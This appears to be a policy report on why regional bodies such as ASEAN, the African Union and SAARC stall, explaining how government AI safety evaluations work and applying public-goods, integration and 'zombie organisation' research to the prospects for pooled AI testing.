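# Why regional technology cooperation bodies stall, and what that means for pooled AI evaluation

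## What regional bodies do, and what it takes to test an AI model

AI evaluation means testing an AI model or system to find out what it can do, how it fails and what harm it could cause. A government might want such a test before its hospitals adopt a chatbot, or before a company releases a model that could help people commit crimes. Many governments cannot test the most advanced models. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that a public agency has to compete with very rich AI companies for engineers, and that not every country has the money or the expertise. The gap is wide in Africa, where Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined twelve evaluation projects and found none that documented all three of dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a mandate of several years.

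The obvious option for states that cannot test advanced AI models alone is to share the work. Neighbouring states have promised each other joint science and technology programmes for decades, and they already have regional organisations to run them. Some of these organisations have working technical centres, but one has not held a summit since 2014. Could states test AI models together, given how these organisations have performed?

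### Three regional bodies

A regional body is a standing organisation of neighbouring states with a founding charter and usually a secretariat, whose permanent staff run it between members' meetings. ASEAN, the African Union and SAARC are examples, and all three have scientific cooperation among their founding aims. They differ most in how they make decisions.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) was founded in August 1967. The January 2026 reprint of its charter lists eleven members, the newest being Timor-Leste, and a secretariat in Jakarta. The *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* bases decisions on "consultation and consensus", so any one member can block them. When members cannot agree, their leaders may choose another way to decide, but the same basic principle applies to those leaders. A formula called ASEAN Minus X lets some members go ahead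 without the rest, but only on economic commitments and only where there is a consensus to use it. Members pay for the secretariat in equal shares, which tends to limit its budget to what the poorest of them will accept.

The African Union is much larger, with 55 member states. Its leaders launched it in Durban in July 2002 to succeed the Organisation of African Unity, founded in 1963. Its secretariat is the African Union Commission in Addis Ababa. Under the Constitutive Act, its founding treaty, heads of state decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, as do foreign ministers, so no single government has a formal veto. In principle, the heads of state could vote to create a new testing body over the objections of a third of the members, but that vote would not secure funding for it.

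The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC) began when the leaders of Bangladesh, Bhutan, India, the Maldives, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka signed the *Charter of the South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation* in Dhaka in December 1985. Afghanistan joined later as the eighth member. The secretariat opened in Kathmandu in January 1987. It was small, and NTI's 2007 profile, *South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC)*, lists a secretary-general, seven directors and general staff. The charter's rules are the strictest of the three. Decisions at every level need unanimity, members may not raise bilateral or contentious issues, and contributions to SAARC's activities are voluntary. Leaders are supposed to meet every year, but they last met in November 2014, according to The Pioneer's *Maldives ready to help revive SAARC* (2026).

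### From declaration to working agency

Regional cooperation usually starts with a declaration at a summit. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that governments often choose the term "declaration" because they want to state an aspiration without creating a binding obligation. Some declarations are binding, such as the 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong, which is a treaty, but most summit declarations on digital technology or AI do not commit anyone to spending money.

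A treaty becomes binding in stages. Negotiators first adopt it, which only fixes the wording, and governments then sign it. If the treaty also needs ratification, signing does not yet bind a state, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, though a signatory must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Each country ratifies through its own procedure, often through parliament. The treaty enters into force once as many states have ratified it as its text requires. ASEAN's charter needed ten ratifications when ASEAN had ten members, so a delay by any one of them could have held up the rest.

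Treaties can take decades to enter into force. The African Union's *OAU/AU Treaties, Conventions, Protocols & Charters* lists a convention on plant health that African governments adopted in September 1967 and that entered into force in October 1992. The same list shows that the Constitutive Act took less than eleven months, so African governments can ratify quickly when they want to, but often they don't. The African Union (2025) reported that 25 of its 65 adopted treaties had yet to enter into force, and attributed this partly to missing translations, outdated texts and a lack of technical capacity in member states.

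A treaty can take effect years before the agencies it creates open. The African Union's Constitutive Act, in force since May 2001, provides for an African Central Bank, an African Monetary Fund and an African Investment Bank, but the Union's website still describes all three as institutions it is working towards. To set up a working agency, governments have to find a host country, agree a budget, hire people and keep paying them. Promises tend to stall between these stages, and a body can collect declarations for years without anyone noticing that no agency has opened.

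States can also cooperate without a treaty by signing a memorandum of understanding, which the United Nations describes as a less formal instrument for operational or technical matters. A memorandum typically needs no ratification, so two government laboratories can start work under one within weeks, but it is also easier to leave than a treaty.

### How an AI evaluation works

Most governments that test AI models do so through an AI safety institute, a specialist government-backed body that tests advanced models and develops testing methods, whatever its official name. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, adds two further tasks, safety research and the exchange of information. It traces these institutes to a British taskforce of April 2023, which became the AI Safety Institute and, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute. Most institutes have no power to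 regulate, but the European Union's AI Office can demand information from developers and penalise them. Ten institutes and equivalent offices, including Kenya's, have run joint tests through an international network.

To see what testing involves, suppose Kenyan officials want to know whether a popular chatbot refuses to help with fraud when asked in Kiswahili. The example is realistic, since Kenya's institute wrote fraud and phishing tasks for a joint test in 2025.

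The first step in testing an AI model is to choose a specific risk. "Is this chatbot safe?" is too broad to test, but a tester can check whether the chatbot will write a text message that impersonates a mobile-money agent and asks for a PIN. The rest of the test depends on this choice, and small states seldom make it. Of three multilingual safety projects that Adan and colleagues compared, only the one with Kenya's fraud tasks introduced risks defined from African contexts.

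The testers then need tasks, in this case perhaps two hundred requests for help with different frauds. They also need harmless requests that look similar, such as a bank clerk asking for a leaflet that warns customers about scams. Otherwise a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Translating an existing English test is quicker than writing a new one, but a scam about a bounced cheque, for example, may be no threat where people pay by phone. Masakhane, an African research community, built its Uhura safety test by translating English ones, and Adan and colleagues warn that this can import Western assumptions. A low score on a translated test might also reflect the translation rather than the model.

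Testers also need access to the model, and the kind of access they get limits what they can learn. With black-box access, they see only the model's answers to their requests, usually through an API, the paid channel that connects outside software to a model on its developer's servers. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's internal workings: the weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the calculations that lead to an answer. For the Kiswahili question, the answers give much of the evidence needed, because the officials care about what the chatbot writes to a user. They are much weaker evidence of whether the refusals would persist if somebody retrained the model, or whether the model behaves differently under test. Adan and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient for many safety-critical properties, though they acknowledge that this depends on the property.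 Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough computing power can examine those workings. Developers that don't publish them decide who gets access and what kind.

Timing matters as much, because a test before release can still change the product or delay it. A test after release can warn users, push the developer into a fix or inform a regulator, but people are already using the model by then. According to Kore and Dhawan, Britain obtained commitments to pre-release access from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023. None of the five African benchmarking projects in the study by Adan and colleagues documented such access, or access to the internals of a proprietary model. A group of small states would probably have to begin by testing released models through their APIs, which requires no special arrangement with the developer.

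Running the test is mostly repetition. A model can give different answers to the same question, so testers ask several times and record the exact version and settings. Sending 200 requests to five chatbots ten times each produces 10,000 answers. Testers either pay API fees or use their own processors, and the cost can be small. One Ugandan speech-recognition study used about 20 hours of processor time, and a study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card. Tests of AI agents, which work through many steps per task, cost far more. Even cheap tests need lasting funding, because free credits run out before the next model appears. IrokoBench, a test of models in African languages, relied on five separate short-term sources of computing.

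Testers then have to score the 10,000 answers. Kiswahili speakers can do this well but slowly, so testers often use a second AI model as the judge and check a sample of its scores by hand. In the 2025 joint test with Kenya's fraud tasks, automated judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so its scores in those languages most needed checking. Testers also need a rule for partial refusals. In an earlier joint test, some models added a disclaimer in Kiswahili and then gave part of the harmful instructions. Whether testers count such answers as refusals can change the final figure considerably.

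The figure also has a margin of error. If a chatbot refuses 180 of 200 fraud requests, each asked once, its refusal rate is 90 per cent, give or take about four points, so a rival at 92 per cent is not measurably safer.

Publishing is the last step. If the testers release every question, others can check the work, but developers can also train their models on the questions, which makes the test worthless. Britain's institute keeps some of its methods confidential for that reason, and it does not certify any system as safe. Results also become outdated. Kore and Dhawan cite researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who found that small changes to an AI product can alter its behaviour unpredictably. Somebody has to repeat the Kiswahili test when the chatbot changes, which is a reason to set up a permanent office rather than a one-off project.

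### What states can pool

In pooled evaluation, several states share the money, staff, computing power, test sets or model access needed to evaluate AI, or the results. Some of these are much easier to share than others.

- Money needs an agreed formula, and the existing formulas are not encouraging: equal shares at ASEAN, voluntary contributions at SAARC.
- Staff can move between institutes on secondment. Britain and the United States agreed early on to exchange personnel.
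- Computing power can serve several countries from one site, and Britain and Canada have a partnership that covers it.
- Access is awkward, because it often isn't the state's to give. A developer that lets one institute test an unreleased model has not thereby let in that institute's neighbours.
- Test sets are cheap to copy, and here small states have something that richer ones lack, namely people who speak the language and know the local frauds.
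- Results cost almost nothing to send. They can contain trade secrets or information that bears on national security, however, so governments hesitate to send them.

A group of states could exchange test sets and results under a memorandum of understanding. A shared computing centre with its own staff needs a host, a budget and some legal standing, so the group would again face the slow process of turning a declaration into an agency. How far a group gets depends heavily on politics. The cases can be compared on five conditions, including the absence of a paralysing rivalry and an output that each member can use at home.

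Comparing them also requires a measure of success that holding meetings cannot satisfy. A promise succeeds when the promised output exists and members use it. For the Kiswahili test, that would mean a finished set of questions, current results, and at least a few governments that consult those results when they buy or regulate a chatbot. A promise has stalled when its deadline has long passed with no output, or when the output exists and members ignore it. The African plant-health convention was therefore stalled for most of the 25 years it took to enter into force, and entering into force did not by itself make it a success.

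## Theories of why states cooperate through regional bodies, or fail to

Governments often fail to finish joint projects that all of them want. African governments all wanted to protect their crops from disease, yet the plant-health convention stalled. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) explains how joint projects can fall short without bad faith or even disagreement. If every member benefits from a result no matter who pays for it, the members as a group will pay too little.

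### Who pays for a shared result

The two American economists used NATO as their main case. They called its military deterrent a collective good, meaning that it is impractical to exclude non-payers, or that one more country can benefit at little or no extra cost. For example, an army that already defends West Germany and France defends Belgium almost for free.

Each state ignores the benefit to its neighbours and contributes to a collective good only until another unit would cost more than it is worth to that state. Suppose one more AI test costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of ten states. The test is worth 40 to the group, but no state would buy it alone. Each state i stops where its own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, MBᵢ = MC, but the group does best where the sum of all states' marginal benefits equals the marginal cost, MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC.

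The model also predicts that large members pay more than their share. Suppose two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, face the same cost per unit of defence, but Big Atlantis values defence more. Once Big Atlantis has bought what it wants, Little Atlantis already has more than it would have bought alone, so in the simplest version of the model it buys nothing. In a more realistic version, the free defence leaves Little Atlantis richer, and it spends part of the gain on more defence but still pays less than its share.

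A testing centre is simpler to analyse than an army because it either opens or it doesn't. Suppose a centre costs $60 million a year and is worth $9 million a year to each of ten states. No state would pay for it alone. If all ten split the cost equally, each pays $6 million and gains $3 million. But a state that drops out while the other nine carry on gains the full $9 million. This is free riding, and the centre can stay open only if enough states keep paying.

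| States that pay | Cost to each | Gain to each payer | Gain to each non-payer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.00 | 3.00 | none left out |
| 9 | 6.67 | 2.33 | 9 |
| 8 | 7.50 | 1.50 | 9 |
| 7 | 8.57 | 0.43 | 9 |
| 6 | 10.00 | −1.00, so the centre closes | 0 |

At least seven states must pay, because six would each owe 10 for something worth 9. With exactly seven, no state gains by switching. A payer who leaves closes the centre and loses its gain of 0.43, and an outsider who joins cuts its gain from 9 to 1.50. With eight, any one payer can leave and the centre stays open. The ten states will therefore tend towards seven payers at best, and since each would rather be one of the three outsiders, they may argue for years and never open the centre. A group of seven is also fragile, because if the cost rises by 5 per cent, to 63, none of the payers gains anything.

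Now suppose one of the ten states values the centre at 40, perhaps because its companies sell chatbots across the region. It still would not pay 60 alone, but it could pay 36 and gain 4, while three others could cover the remaining 24 by paying 8 each and gain 1 each. The centre then needs four payers instead of seven. A state that valued it at more than 60 would open it alone, and the others would use it without paying. The weakness of the four-payer arrangement is that if the state paying 36 leaves, the centre again needs seven payers, from the nine states that remain.

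The statistics in the 1966 article fit this account, but they are limited. Among fourteen NATO members in 1964, larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence. The rank correlation was 0.49, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The United States spent 9.0 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Larger economies also came closer to paying their full United Nations quotas in 1961, with a correlation of 0.40 across 97 members. For foreign aid, the figures supported the prediction in one year and fell just short of statistical significance in another.

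Portugal fits the theory poorly, because it had the second-smallest economy of the fourteen but spent the second-highest share on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser explained this by pointing out that Portugal was also fighting an independence movement in Angola, so its army served a national purpose besides the common one. Sandler (1993), in *The Economic Theory of Alliances*, a survey of the next quarter-century of work, sets out a "joint product" model for such cases, in which the same spending yields both a common and a private benefit. This revision makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because its defenders can find a private benefit to explain almost any small state that spends heavily.

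More useful evidence comes from NATO's shared depots and pipelines, where members negotiated in advance what percentage each would pay of any addition. There the pattern reversed, and smaller economies tended to pay a larger share of their income (a rank correlation of −0.54). Private benefit again explains part of this, since the facilities stood in continental Europe and became the host country's property. But a state that pays a fixed tenth of each addition also gets ten times what it spends, which is a good reason to vote for more.

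### Publishing test results or keeping them for members

Collective goods differ in how separate contributions combine. Sandler lists this difference among the extensions of the theory, under the name "technology of public supply". For AI testing, it determines who needs to contribute.

One good test of a publicly available model can serve everyone. If Britain's institute publishes a careful test of a chatbot that anybody can buy, Kenya gains little by repeating it. Economists call this a best-shot good because the best single effort sets the level for all, and the most efficient arrangement is to let the most capable state do the work. Coverage of many languages is instead the sum of what many contributors add, because a Kiswahili test reveals little about how the same chatbot behaves in Telugu. If a state leaves, the group loses coverage of its language. Security is a weakest-link good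 because, if ten institutes share access to an unreleased model, the least careful one determines how secure the model is.

Free riding is therefore a bigger danger for general tests than for language tests. A small state can sensibly wait for someone else's general test, as long as that test covers risks that matter to it. Each state has its own reason to contribute to language tests, because nobody else is likely to write questions in its language and its ministries need the results.

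Members could also reduce free riding by keeping the results to themselves, which would turn a public good into what economists call a club good. In the ten-state example, an outsider would then get 0 instead of 9. A state that pays 6 to join gains 3, so all ten pay.

Secrecy harms the excluded states first. If three states stay out anyway, sending them the results would have cost almost nothing and would have been worth 27 to them. Outside researchers also lose the chance to find mistakes in the tests. Members can be harmed too, because a chatbot that writes convincing scam messages in a neighbouring country can also write them to members' own citizens. A club that found a serious danger would therefore be under heavy pressure to publish, and everyone would know that in advance. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed the same problem in alliances, where a threat to expel an ally is hard to believe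 if that ally's defeat would strengthen the common enemy.

A better bargain is probably to publish the findings and reward contributors in ways that don't require secrecy, such as a vote on which languages and risks to test next, staff training, or a few weeks' notice before publication. Members can still keep the test questions confidential.

### Whether technical work spreads into politics

The theories so far assume that each state's preferences are fixed. Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, thought that cooperation changes what people want. In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas (1958) studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries had put their coal and steel industries under common rules. He defined integration as a process in which political actors "shift their loyalties, expectations, and political activities toward a new center".

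The mechanism is spillover, which Acharya and Johnston's *Comparing regional institutions* describes as the tendency of regional groups to take on more issues, so that cooperation on "low politics" gradually leads to cooperation on "high politics", such as security. For example, a common coal market achieves little if national railways charge more to carry foreign coal, so officials in charge of coal soon have to deal with freight rates. Companies and unions that gain from the common market then take their demands to the regional office instead of their own governments. A joint AI testing office could grow in the same way. It might begin by translating test questions and end up drafting a common rule after companies complain that ten governments set ten different pass marks for the same test.

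Spillover depends on organised groups pushing for it and governments allowing it. The European Community's technical work did not stop the French president, Charles de Gaulle, from withdrawing his ministers from its meetings in 1965. He kept them away for about seven months, partly to block a planned move to majority voting. The crisis ended with an understanding that a government could insist on unanimity when very important interests were at stake.

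The theory did worse outside Europe. Haas (1961), in *International Integration*, asked whether techniques developed in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels could work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo. He argued that integration went faster in regions with strong interest groups, advanced industry and similar political parties, which many newly independent states lacked. Acharya and Johnston record that he later conceded that in the third world his model had served "only to accurately predict difficulties and failures of regional integration". They also report that Joseph Nye, another American political scientist, explained these difficulties by personal styles of rule and a shortage of middle-level administrators, whom a growing regional office needs.

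Haas (1976), in *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration*, argued that theories of regional integration were becoming obsolete. One of the assumptions he gave up was that a government with conflicting ties to its neighbours and to outsiders should favour its neighbours. This applies to AI testing because the most advanced models and much of the testing skill are outside the regions that want to pool their testing. A small state that can get help from Britain or the United States has less reason to wait for a regional office.

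Later scholars disagree about how much of Haas's theory survives. Rosamond, in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies*, objects that critics attack a static caricature of a theory that was dynamic and open. Mattli, assessing Haas's work on other regions, finds that several of his insights apply well beyond Europe but attributes the neglect of his later work to its methodological faults. Spillover seems safest as a description of what can happen once an office is useful to organised groups, and it explains much less about how the office gets its first budget.

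### Demand for a result, and a state that can lead

In *The Logic of Regional Integration* (1999), Walter Mattli argued that integration succeeds when companies demand it and governments are able to supply it. Demand comes from businesses that expect large gains from trading across the region and press for common rules. For instance, a bank that wants to use one chatbot in ten countries would gain from a test that all ten regulators accept. Leaders become more willing to integrate when their economies are in trouble, but even willing leaders can fail to agree, because each wants their own country's rules to become the common ones.

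An undisputed leading state can solve this problem because the others can settle on its rules, and it can compensate members that lose from the change. Prussia played this part in the German customs union of the nineteenth century. The theory predicts that a region with strong demand and an accepted leader will integrate, and that one with neither will not. The large state in the cost-sharing example only pays, while Mattli's leader also settles whose standard to use.

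But a large state may not want to lead. Hulse (2016), in *Regional Powers and Leadership in Regional Institutions*, compared Nigeria in the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) with South Africa in the Southern African Development Community, and warns at the outset that regional powers are not always benevolent leaders. Neighbours may also refuse to follow. According to *Foundations of Collective Action in Asia*, no aspiring leader of Asian regionalism has had both resources and legitimacy since the Second World War. The United States and Japan had resources but lacked legitimacy. India and China in the 1940s and 1950s, and later Indonesia and ASEAN, had legitimacy but lacked resources. The resulting institutions shaped regional norms but solved few problems.

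The Asian record suggests a narrower version of Mattli's condition, in which the other states must accept the leader. Their acceptance is hard to win when one state provides most of the funding. A government that contributes 36 of the centre's 60 will expect a large say in what the centre tests, and if it uses that influence to protect its own companies, the other nine states have no reason to trust the results.

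### What decision rules can change

Regional bodies in different parts of the world are designed differently even though they face broadly similar problems, so their tasks alone do not explain their design. European bodies tend to be formal and to intrude on national sovereignty, while Asian ones are informal and often called "talk-shops". *Crafting Cooperation* (Acharya and Johnston, 2007) examines this puzzle and asks whether the formal bodies get more done. If design matters in its own right, groups of states with similar interests should get different results under different rules.

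Cause and effect are difficult to separate here. States that already trust each other may be the ones that write strong rules, so strong rules and good results could appear together without one causing the other. Haas, comparing regions, similarly traced the lack of strong regional institutions outside Europe to social and economic conditions. The book's case studies cannot settle this, partly because the editors let each contributor choose which design features to examine. Acharya and Johnston (2007), in *Conclusion*, accordingly describe their findings on design and cooperation as tentative.

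Simple arithmetic gives a reason to expect the voting rule to matter, because a unanimity requirement can block many proposals even when no state is hostile. Suppose each state agrees to a proposal with probability 0.9 and decides independently of the others. The chance that all agree is 59 per cent for five states and 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) for ten. If only seven of the ten need to agree, the chance rises to 99 per cent. On the same assumptions, a proposal that needed unanimity would pass 43 per cent of the time among SAARC's eight members, 31 per cent among ASEAN's eleven, and about once in 330 attempts among the African Union's 55.

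In reality states do not decide independently. Small members often follow a large neighbour, or respond to the same crisis, which makes unanimity more likely than 35 per cent. If all ten always moved together, the likelihood would be 90 per cent. Rivalry makes unanimity less likely. If one state opposes whatever its rival proposes, those proposals can never pass unanimously, however willing the other eight are, and an average probability of 0.9 does not describe the group. A government that blocks a proposal this year will also probably block it next year, so ten attempts improve the odds less than they would if each decision were independent.

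Officials can also water a proposal down until nobody objects, which Haas called lowest-common-denominator accommodation. A veto therefore seldom shows up as a failed vote, and a body can agree unanimously every year on texts that commit its members to nothing.

Majority voting doesn't remove the problem either. A vote of seven to three would approve the testing centre, and seven payers could just afford it, but nobody could easily make the three who voted no pay or use the results. *Integrating Regions* notes that powerful members are unlikely to accept one country, one vote, and that even bodies with majority rules tend to find ways to decide by consensus in practice. France's boycott led to this in Europe.

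Cooperation is harder in larger bodies. Chacha (2011), in *The Evolution of Regional Integration Arrangements in the Developing World*, argues that a larger membership brings more varied preferences and makes it more expensive to compensate reluctant states. For a testing body, more members bring wider language coverage but also more vetoes. Letting a few states start and others join later would probably resolve this, as long as the rules don't require every member's permission to start.

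### When rulers want the organisation but not the output

All of these theories assume that governments want the promised result. Jeffrey Herbst, who wrote on Africa in the book that Acharya and Johnston edited, doubted this. He wrote in 2007 that African leaders like the kinds of regional cooperation that "highlight sovereignty, help secure national leaders, and ask little in return". *Whose Regionalism in Africa?*, from the European think tank ECDPM, quotes Herbst and calls this pattern symbolic regionalism. Leaders use summits to show each other support and to raise the standing of governments that are often authoritarian. Not carrying out the agreements can then be a deliberate strategy, and from the leaders' point of view the organisation hasn't failed. Söderbaum (2010) goes further in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, arguing that African regional organisations help sustain corruption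 and clientelism, the exchange of favours for political support.

If this theory is right, rulers will sign agreements readily and attend summits, but will not fund or carry out anything that would leave them with less power or money. More staff and better rules would change little.

Leaders have sometimes accepted more than this. *Changing Approaches to Interference in the Global South* describes how, in the late 1970s and early 1980s, governments in Africa and Latin America began to give their regional organisations authority over human rights, after decades of rejecting any interference. They were responding to human-rights enforcement aimed at their regions, so they may have made the concession to protect their own position. The organisations also differ. The Carnegie Endowment (2018), an American think tank, described ECOWAS as an exception among African bodies that often lack strong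 champions of democratic norms.

It blamed the general weakness largely on underfunding, a simpler explanation than Herbst's. The two explanations are hard to tell apart, since leaders who want no output will not fund it. Treaties offer a rough check. The practical obstacles that the African Union blames for its unfinished treaties would slow all treaties alike. If Herbst is right, treaties that raise leaders' standing should go through quickly. The Constitutive Act, which set up a new organisation with a new summit, went through quickly. That favours Herbst, though one treaty is not much evidence.

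### Five conditions

These arguments and the two worked examples suggest five conditions under which a regional body is likely to produce something its members use. No author proposes all five together. This report combines them to compare South Asia, Southeast Asia, Africa and the joint AI tests on the same questions.

- There is no paralysing rivalry among the largest members. The argument comes from Mattli's undisputed leader and from the veto example, where one hostile pair defeats eight willing states. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that some mutual suspicion could even help an alliance, because it makes each member spend more on its own forces. That works when members act separately, but a joint centre needs them to agree.
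- The decision rule is one that a single member cannot block. This rests on the veto arithmetic and on the case that Acharya and Johnston make for studying design. What counts is whether some members can go ahead in practice, whatever the charter allows.
- One state leads and pays. Cost-sharing theory explains why a state that values the result highly will pay more than its share, and Mattli explains why the others need somebody to settle on. Hulse gives reason to check whether the state that could lead actually does.
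- Money and staff are secure. Free riding leaves joint bodies short of money even when everyone approves of them, and Nye saw what a shortage of administrators does to governments. The political scientist Julia Gray puts the quality and independence of the staff at the centre of her own theory.
- Each member can use the output at home. A private benefit gives even small states a reason to contribute, and without one Herbst's empty summitry is the likely result. ECDPM found that African regional commitments often go beyond what national politics leaves room for, so an output can be useful on paper and still go unused.

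The conditions overlap, and the theories don't explain how to judge their relative importance. A body that people in its member states use will raise money more easily, and a leading state can make up for a bad budget formula while it stays interested. A body that met nearly all five conditions and still stalled, or met hardly any and worked for decades, would be evidence against the list.

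## Statistical studies of how often international organisations stall

The five conditions come from theory and a handful of cases, which can't show how common stalling is. Most datasets record only whether an organisation exists, so an office that has produced nothing for twenty years counts the same as the European Union. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to distinguish active organisations from inactive ones.

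### Alive, zombie or dead

Gray, of the University of Pennsylvania, studied 70 economic organisations over the period 1948 to 2013. Each had a secretariat and aimed for at least free trade among its members. She chose trade bodies because they share a measurable goal.

She gave each organisation a status for every year, based on whether it was active and whether its members traded with each other as much as expected. She judged activity mainly from the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a reference directory.

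| Yearbook entry for the year | Trade at or above the expected level | Trade below the expected level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active | Alive | Zombie |
| Missing or inactive | Dead | Dead |

The expected level comes from a gravity model. Two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. In outline, the model is

ln T = a + b₁ ln Y₁ + b₂ ln Y₂ − b₃ ln D + adjustments for a shared language, colonial past or border

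where T is the trade between two countries, Y₁ and Y₂ are the sizes of their economies, D is the distance between their capitals and ln is the natural logarithm. Economists estimate a and the b's from records of actual trade. Gray subtracted predicted from actual trade for every pair of members and added up the differences. Suppose the model predicts trade of $10 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion for the three pairs in a three-member organisation, and the real figures are 9, 5 and 1. The differences are −1, +1 and −1, which add up to −1, so the organisation is a zombie that year even though one pair did better than predicted.

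Gray's abstract reports that about 52 per cent of organisations were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. These are almost certainly shares of organisation-years, because she coded each organisation once a year and describes the shares as holding "across various years". Seventy organisations with an average life of 19 years make about 1,330 organisation-years, of which roughly 500 would be zombie years. Those could come from 27 organisations that were always zombies, or from all 70 being stuck for about seven years each.

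Some organisations change status. The Mano River Union in West Africa went from dead to zombie in 1992, when it began to meet more often but its members still traded little. The Arab Maghreb Union, which has five North African members, went from zombie in 1994 to alive in 2013, after its first full meeting in eighteen years. That revival was a poor guide to the union's future, since Algeria cut diplomatic ties with fellow member Morocco in 2021.

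Gray classifies ASEAN and the Southern African Development Community as alive and the Community of Sahel-Saharan States as a zombie. Her data end in 2013, a year before SAARC's last summit, so they don't cover its worst period.

The 38 per cent depends heavily on the trade benchmark. A fitted model predicts roughly the average, so many pairs of countries will always fall below it, however good their secretariats are. Gray also acknowledges that states belong to several trade agreements at once, which makes it hard to attribute their trade to any one organisation. The benchmark also doesn't measure work outside trade. ECOWAS never did much for trade, but it turned to security in 1990 and, by Gray's account, now has what many consider the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa. Similarly, a regional body that ran excellent AI tests but did little for trade could be classed as a zombie.

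Gray checked her categories against three earlier ratings of economic organisations and found good agreement (a consistency score of 0.83 out of 1). But those ratings also concern economic integration, so the check gives little evidence about whether her categories suit technical work.

### Staff, location and independence

Gray's explanation for the differences starts with hiring. Organisations in the same region compete for the same capable officials, and a secretariat needs both good staff and enough independence to let them act. Her example is the Caribbean Community, CARICOM, whose secretariat is in Georgetown, Guyana. The founders chose the city to acknowledge the role of Guyana's prime minister, Forbes Burnham, in creating the organisation. The choice was reasonable at the time, since Guyana's income per head in 1960 was $299, not far below Barbados's $379.

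Guyana then fell behind, and violent crime in Georgetown rose. Consultants who reviewed the secretariat in 2012 found that it struggled to fill senior posts. Young recruits left once the job had improved their CVs, and many of the committed senior staff were past retirement age. The consultants partly blamed the location. Guyana has since become a major oil producer. If Gray's theory is right, recruitment should get easier as Georgetown becomes a better place to live.

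No one has comparable data on staff quality across dozens of secretariats, so Gray used location as a stand-in. The US State Department pays its employees extra for living in difficult cities, and she compared this hardship pay across the cities that host secretariats in each region. It was zero in Brussels and Gaborone, 25 per cent in Jakarta and Georgetown, and 50 per cent in Freetown, where the Mano River Union has its headquarters. She measured independence on a scale from 0 to 5, built by the political scientist Yoram Haftel, which rates how much authority an organisation's institutions exercise in practice.

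Both measures had the associations she expected. With both in the model, one extra point of relative hardship multiplied the odds of being a zombie rather than alive by about five (e^1.67). CARICOM scores about one on that scale, where the model gives an organisation roughly equal chances of being alive or a zombie. Greater independence was associated with lower odds of being dead or a zombie. In a simpler test that compared zombies with all other organisations, location still mattered but independence had no statistically significant effect. The evidence that independence prevents stagnation is therefore weaker than the evidence that it prevents death. The hardship figures start only in 1997, so the findings on location cover a fraction of the 65 years.

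Two other results bear on the five conditions. Organisations whose members had armed disputes with each other were less likely to die and, in two of the three main models, more likely to be zombies. This would be expected if rivals neither use their organisation nor bother to close it, but the link to zombies was not statistically significant once Gray included both of her main measures. The number of competing organisations in a region, which is central to her theory, predicted neither deaths nor zombies.

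ASEAN fits the theory badly. Gray counts it as alive, although its secretariat is in a city with the same hardship rate as Georgetown and its institutions score only 1 out of 5 for independence. This may be because companies can trade across Southeast Asia without much help from the secretariat in Jakarta. An AI test needs an office or a government to hire people to write and run it, so weak staffing would probably harm a testing body more than a trade bloc.

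### Do governments send hopeless bodies to bad cities?

The causation could run the other way. Governments that expect an organisation to fail might put it in an unattractive city and give it no power.

Gray replies that states have no obligation to create organisations, so they are unlikely to rent a building and hire staff for one they expect to fail. Cities also change in ways that founders can't foresee, as Georgetown did. Her models control for how similarly members vote at the United Nations, on the theory that states that disagree are more likely to design an organisation to fail.

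The point about Georgetown is the most convincing, because the decline came after the decision. The claim that nobody would pay for a hopeless organisation is weaker. Herbst's account of African summits suggests that rulers may want the meetings and the prestige without the output, and a modest office costs little. United Nations votes don't measure whether governments want output, since governments can vote alike and all want an organisation that does nothing. The result on independence has a similar problem. Governments that want results may both let officials act and remove their trade barriers, so the independence need not have caused the trade.

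### How often organisations disappear

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that 218 of the 561 intergovernmental organisations in its data, or 39 per cent, had ceased to exist by 2015. All 561 were founded between 1815 and 2005, and those that ended had lasted 23 years on average. The paper counts an organisation as dead only after ten years without activity, so most of Gray's zombies, which still operate, would count as survivors.

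Many of these deaths were reorganisations. Successors replaced 61 of the 218, and another 40 merged or joined a larger body. Members dissolved, abandoned or let expire about 110, a fifth of all 561 organisations. Whether a study counts reorganisations as deaths explains much of the disagreement about the death rate. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) used a similar dataset of 532 organisations but did not count replaced or merged bodies as dead, and found 136 deaths, about a quarter. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) found that 10 per cent of major organisations had died, against 33 per cent of minor ones, where a major organisation was one with a large membership, strong institutions or a substantial staff.

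Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also estimated that technical and scientific organisations had about 40 per cent less risk of dying at any given age than economic ones. By her count, the First World War ended 2 of the 19 technical organisations then in existence and 14 of the other 28. The survivors included the International Telecommunication Union and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which did useful work that threatened nobody.

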